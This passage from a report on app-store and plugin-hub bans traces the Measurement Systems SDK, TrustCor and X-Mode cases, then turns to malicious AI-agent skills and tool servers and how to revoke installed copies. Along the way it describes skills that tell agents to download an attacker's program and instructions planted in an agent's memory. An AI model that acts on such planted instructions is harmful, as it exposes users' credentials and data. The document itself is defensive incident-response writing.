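Depending on the app, the SDK collected phone numbers, email addresses, precise location and whatever the user had copied to the clipboard, which could include passwords. AppCensus reported the SDK to Google on 20 October 2021. Google had removed the apps by 25 March 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Mega-Popular Muslim Prayer Apps Were Secretly Harvesting Phone Numbers*, so users were exposed for up to 156 days after the report. The 11 apps confirmed by AppCensus had at least 46 million installations, and Gizmodo gives a total of more than 60 million downloads. Both figures may count the same person more than once, since one person may install several of the apps.

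Reardon's *concerns about Trustcor* (2022) reports that Google told developers to remove the SDK or lose their place in the store, but mentions no deadline. TechHQ's *A dozen Android apps are harvesting data and Google has banned them* notes that apps could return once they had dropped the code.

Bitdefender pointed out that removing the apps from the store did not stop the SDK from collecting data on phones that still had them. AppCensus found that the collecting server's domain name had begun to point to 127.0.0.1, the address a device uses for itself. This change could stop the collection because data sent to that name would no longer leave the phone, but whoever controlled the domain could reverse it.

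The discovery also affected TrustCor, a certificate authority, which is a company that issues the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In November 2022 Reardon gave Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, evidence that Measurement Systems had close links to TrustCor. Mozilla gave TrustCor two weeks to answer in a public discussion. A TrustCor executive denied any overlap in officers, but Mozilla concluded that the two companies had shared officers until at least 2021. Mozilla decided to reject TrustCor certificates issued after 30 November 2022, although it had no evidence that TrustCor had issued any improperly. It would still accept existing website certificates until they expired, which gave their owners time to replace them.

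### How well the bans worked

Critics of app stores often complain that outsiders have to find the abuse for them, and outsiders did find the abuse behind both bans and in the SpinOk and BidMachine cases. Google (2018) also describes opening an investigation into advertising fraud after receiving reports about apps in its store. Google's action against mParticle's old versions, however, followed from a change in its own policy. Stores may also block SDKs without announcing it, whereas researchers and journalists publish what they find. The public cases therefore show that stores have missed serious abuse, but not how much they catch.

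Developers bear much of the disruption. The developer of a stock-trading game told The Markup that X-Mode had paid him $800 to $1,000 a month, about a quarter of his revenue. He dropped it voluntarily in 2019. A developer equally dependent on X-Mode in December 2020 would have had a week or two to prepare for losing that money. This is less unfair than what happened to SimBad's developers, because those using X-Mode had chosen to sell location data, though some did not know that the military was among the buyers. The supplier suffered too. X-Mode had advertised monthly data on more than 25% of American adults, and Outlogic later claimed only about 10%.

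One concern is that a banned supplier will return under another name. X-Mode fits this concern better than Measurement Systems does, because its business continued as Outlogic, though the connection was public. In the Measurement Systems case, Reardon found that a company registration in Virginia became inactive after Google acted.

Apps can also move from one banned supplier to another. Two Quran apps that had sold data to X-Mode in 2019 later appeared on AppCensus's list of apps with the Measurement Systems SDK. Developers have the same reason to sell data to another supplier after one is banned. EFF was still finding undisclosed location sharing in 2026.

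Banned plugin suppliers can return more easily than banned SDK suppliers, since copying a skill takes almost no work. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports that attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names and new authors, and that one attacker used a program to create more than 40 skills with the same pattern. A hub that bans only the account will have to ban the same supplier again under a new name. It should also block the files, close variants of them and the servers they contact, and use its identity checks to look for new accounts opened by the same person.

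### Delisting does not disable installed copies

Delisting removes a plugin from a hub so that nobody else can install it there. Revocation disables the copies that people already have. The difference matters for every kind of plugin:

| Plugin | What remains after delisting | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The folder on the user's computer | The agent refuses to load it, or an administrator deletes it |
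| Local tool server | The program, which may still be running | Someone stops the program and prevents it from restarting |
| Remote tool server | The agent's connection, and any account access the user granted | The agent blocks the server, and the user or the account provider cancels the access |

Blocking the connection to a remote tool server does not revoke access the user has already given it. If the user allowed the server to read a mailbox, the supplier may hold a token that works even when the agent is switched off.

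The removals of 2026 mainly affected listings. By 5 February, 68 of the 76 malicious skills that Snyk's researchers had confirmed were no longer available on ClawHub. People could still install the other eight, some of which resembled skills that researchers had already reported. Snyk checked whether each skill could still be installed, not whether existing copies still ran. In August, Vercel and Microsoft removed the cloned Paperclip skills and their repositories. This did not delete copies already on users' computers, so an agent with an old copy could still read the instruction to download the attacker's program.

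Some skills update without going through the hub. Snyk describes a skill for Moltbook, a service with 1.5 million users, that has the agent check Moltbook's website every few hours and download new instructions. If a hub delisted the skill, installed copies could still receive instructions from the website. Snyk does not accuse Moltbook of misusing this power.

On phones, Google Play Protect can disable or remove a harmful app after installation. The common plugin format leaves installation to each agent product, so a deployer cannot assume that its agent will do the same. The deployer should ask the hub and the agent's maker whether they can disable installed copies, how quickly they tell users, and whether they share their block lists. Unless they can demonstrate this by disabling a harmless test plugin, the deployer should assume that a delisted plugin is still on every machine that installed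 it.

A shared block list could be simple. Each entry would contain the file's hash, the affected versions, the supplier's account, any malicious server addresses and the reason for the block. Hubs could use it to stop new uploads, and agents could check it before loading a plugin.

### How quickly exposure grows

Suppose that people install a malicious plugin 500 times a day for 12 days before a hub delists it. Nobody removes a copy without being told to. The danger depends on how long each copy remains active, so it helps to count copy-days, where one copy active for one day is one copy-day:

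```
copies installed                   = 500 × 12     = 6,000
average age at delisting           = 12 / 2       = 6 days
exposure before delisting          = 6,000 × 6    = 36,000 copy-days

next 30 days, delisting only       = 6,000 × 30   = 180,000 copy-days
next 30 days, daily revocation     = 6,000 × 0.5  = 3,000 copy-days
```

Delisting a plugin prevents new installs but leaves all 6,000 existing copies active. If every agent checks a revocation list once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, copies keep running for an average of 12 hours and at most 24 after the plugin is listed there. If 10% of the agents never check, 600 copies stay active and add 18,000 copy-days over the month. Someone then has to contact those users directly.

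Halving the time to discovery, to six days, would cut the exposure before delisting by three quarters. There would be 3,000 copies with an average age of three days, or 9,000 copy-days.

Copy-days are a poor measure of the harm from a plugin that steals every password in its first minute. Revocation can stop further theft, but the thief can still use the stolen passwords until someone changes them.

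### Removing a plugin from an organisation

A deployer that discovers a malicious plugin should act in this order:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect its machine from the network, but do not delete anything yet. Copy the plugin's files, the logs and the agent's saved memory to a separate machine. For a remote tool server, save its latest list of tools and its recorded answers.
2. Revoke the credentials that the plugin could have reached, working from a clean machine. Cancel access tokens and open sessions as well as changing passwords. If the logs do not show which credentials it read, replace them all.
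3. Disable every copy in the organisation. Search by file hash as well as by name, and look for other plugins that contain or install the same code.
4. Inspect what the agent will use next time it starts. This includes its memory, standing instructions, hooks, scheduled tasks, permissions and list of tool servers. Compare them with a backup from before the installation, or rebuild the agent if there is no reliable backup.
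5. Tell users what happened and what they need to do. Report the plugin to the hub and the agent's maker, with the evidence.
6. Give the supplier a way to appeal, and have someone who did not make the original decision hear it.

In an emergency, different people can carry out the first two steps at the same time, since an attacker may already be using the credentials. The fourth step is easy to overlook once the plugin is gone, but an instruction planted in the agent's memory or an attacker's address left in a project's settings can still do harm.

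The notice should be specific enough for people to act on. Suppose that an attacker took over the account of the supplier of sheet-tidy, the payroll office's spreadsheet plugin, and published a malicious version:

```
Plugin:         sheet-tidy, version 2.4.0 only
Affected:       Anyone who used the payroll agent, 11 to 14 January
What happened:  An attacker took over the supplier's account and added
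                a script that copies saved passwords
What we did:    Disabled version 2.4.0; replaced the agent's own logins
What to do:     Change any password you saved on the agent's machine
Questions to:   Head of payroll systems
```

The office can block version 2.4.0 and refuse new versions until the supplier has recovered its account and passed the identity check again. If version 2.3.1 still matches its approved hash, staff could return to it after rebuilding the agent. The office doesn't need to ban this supplier permanently, but a supplier that added the script deliberately should lose approval for all its plugins.

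### Wrongful removal and the off switch

Even careful reviewers misjudge whether plugins are malicious. Yang and colleagues relabelled 157 skills and judged 34 of them harmless. If a hub had already revoked all 157, it would have disabled those 34 for everyone who used them.

The timing of an appeal should depend on the evidence and the danger. If a plugin is sending passwords to a stranger, the hub should disable it first and hear the supplier's appeal afterwards. If the dispute is about whether a plugin collects slightly too much data, the hub can stop new installations and give the supplier two weeks to reply before acting on existing ones. Mozilla's handling of TrustCor is a useful model because Mozilla asked its questions publicly, set a deadline for answers and published its reasons. The decision was severe for a company that had not been shown to misuse certificates, but outsiders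 could examine the evidence and the company's reply.

A central revocation list is also dangerous in itself. One mistaken entry could disable a plugin at thousands of organisations at once, including some that depend on it for emergency calls. Someone who gained control of the list could disable security plugins before an attack. The list's owner could use it against a competitor, or a government could press the owner to switch off a lawful tool.

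Several limits would reduce these risks:

- The list can disable plugins but cannot install or change anything.
- Two people must approve each entry, and agents accept only entries with a valid signature.
- Except in emergencies, an entry takes effect on a small share of agents first, so that a mistake shows up before it reaches everyone.
- Each entry identifies exact versions and gives a reason that users can read. An emergency entry expires after a few days unless a second review confirms it.
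- A deployer can override an entry for its own agents, but a named person must accept responsibility and record why.

Some deployers will use the override to keep a malicious plugin running. Agent makers could refuse overrides for files that contain identified malware and allow them when the dispute is about policy or data collection. Individual users rarely have anyone to investigate a warning, so for them the agent should disable the plugin by default and explain how to appeal.

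Agents also need a rule for when they can't reach the revocation list. If they keep running all plugins indefinitely, an attacker can defeat revocation by blocking the connection, but if they stop immediately, a failure at the list's owner halts everyone's work. A reasonable compromise is to accept the last copy of the list for 48 hours, then suspend plugins that can make payments or read sensitive files and let those with little access keep running.
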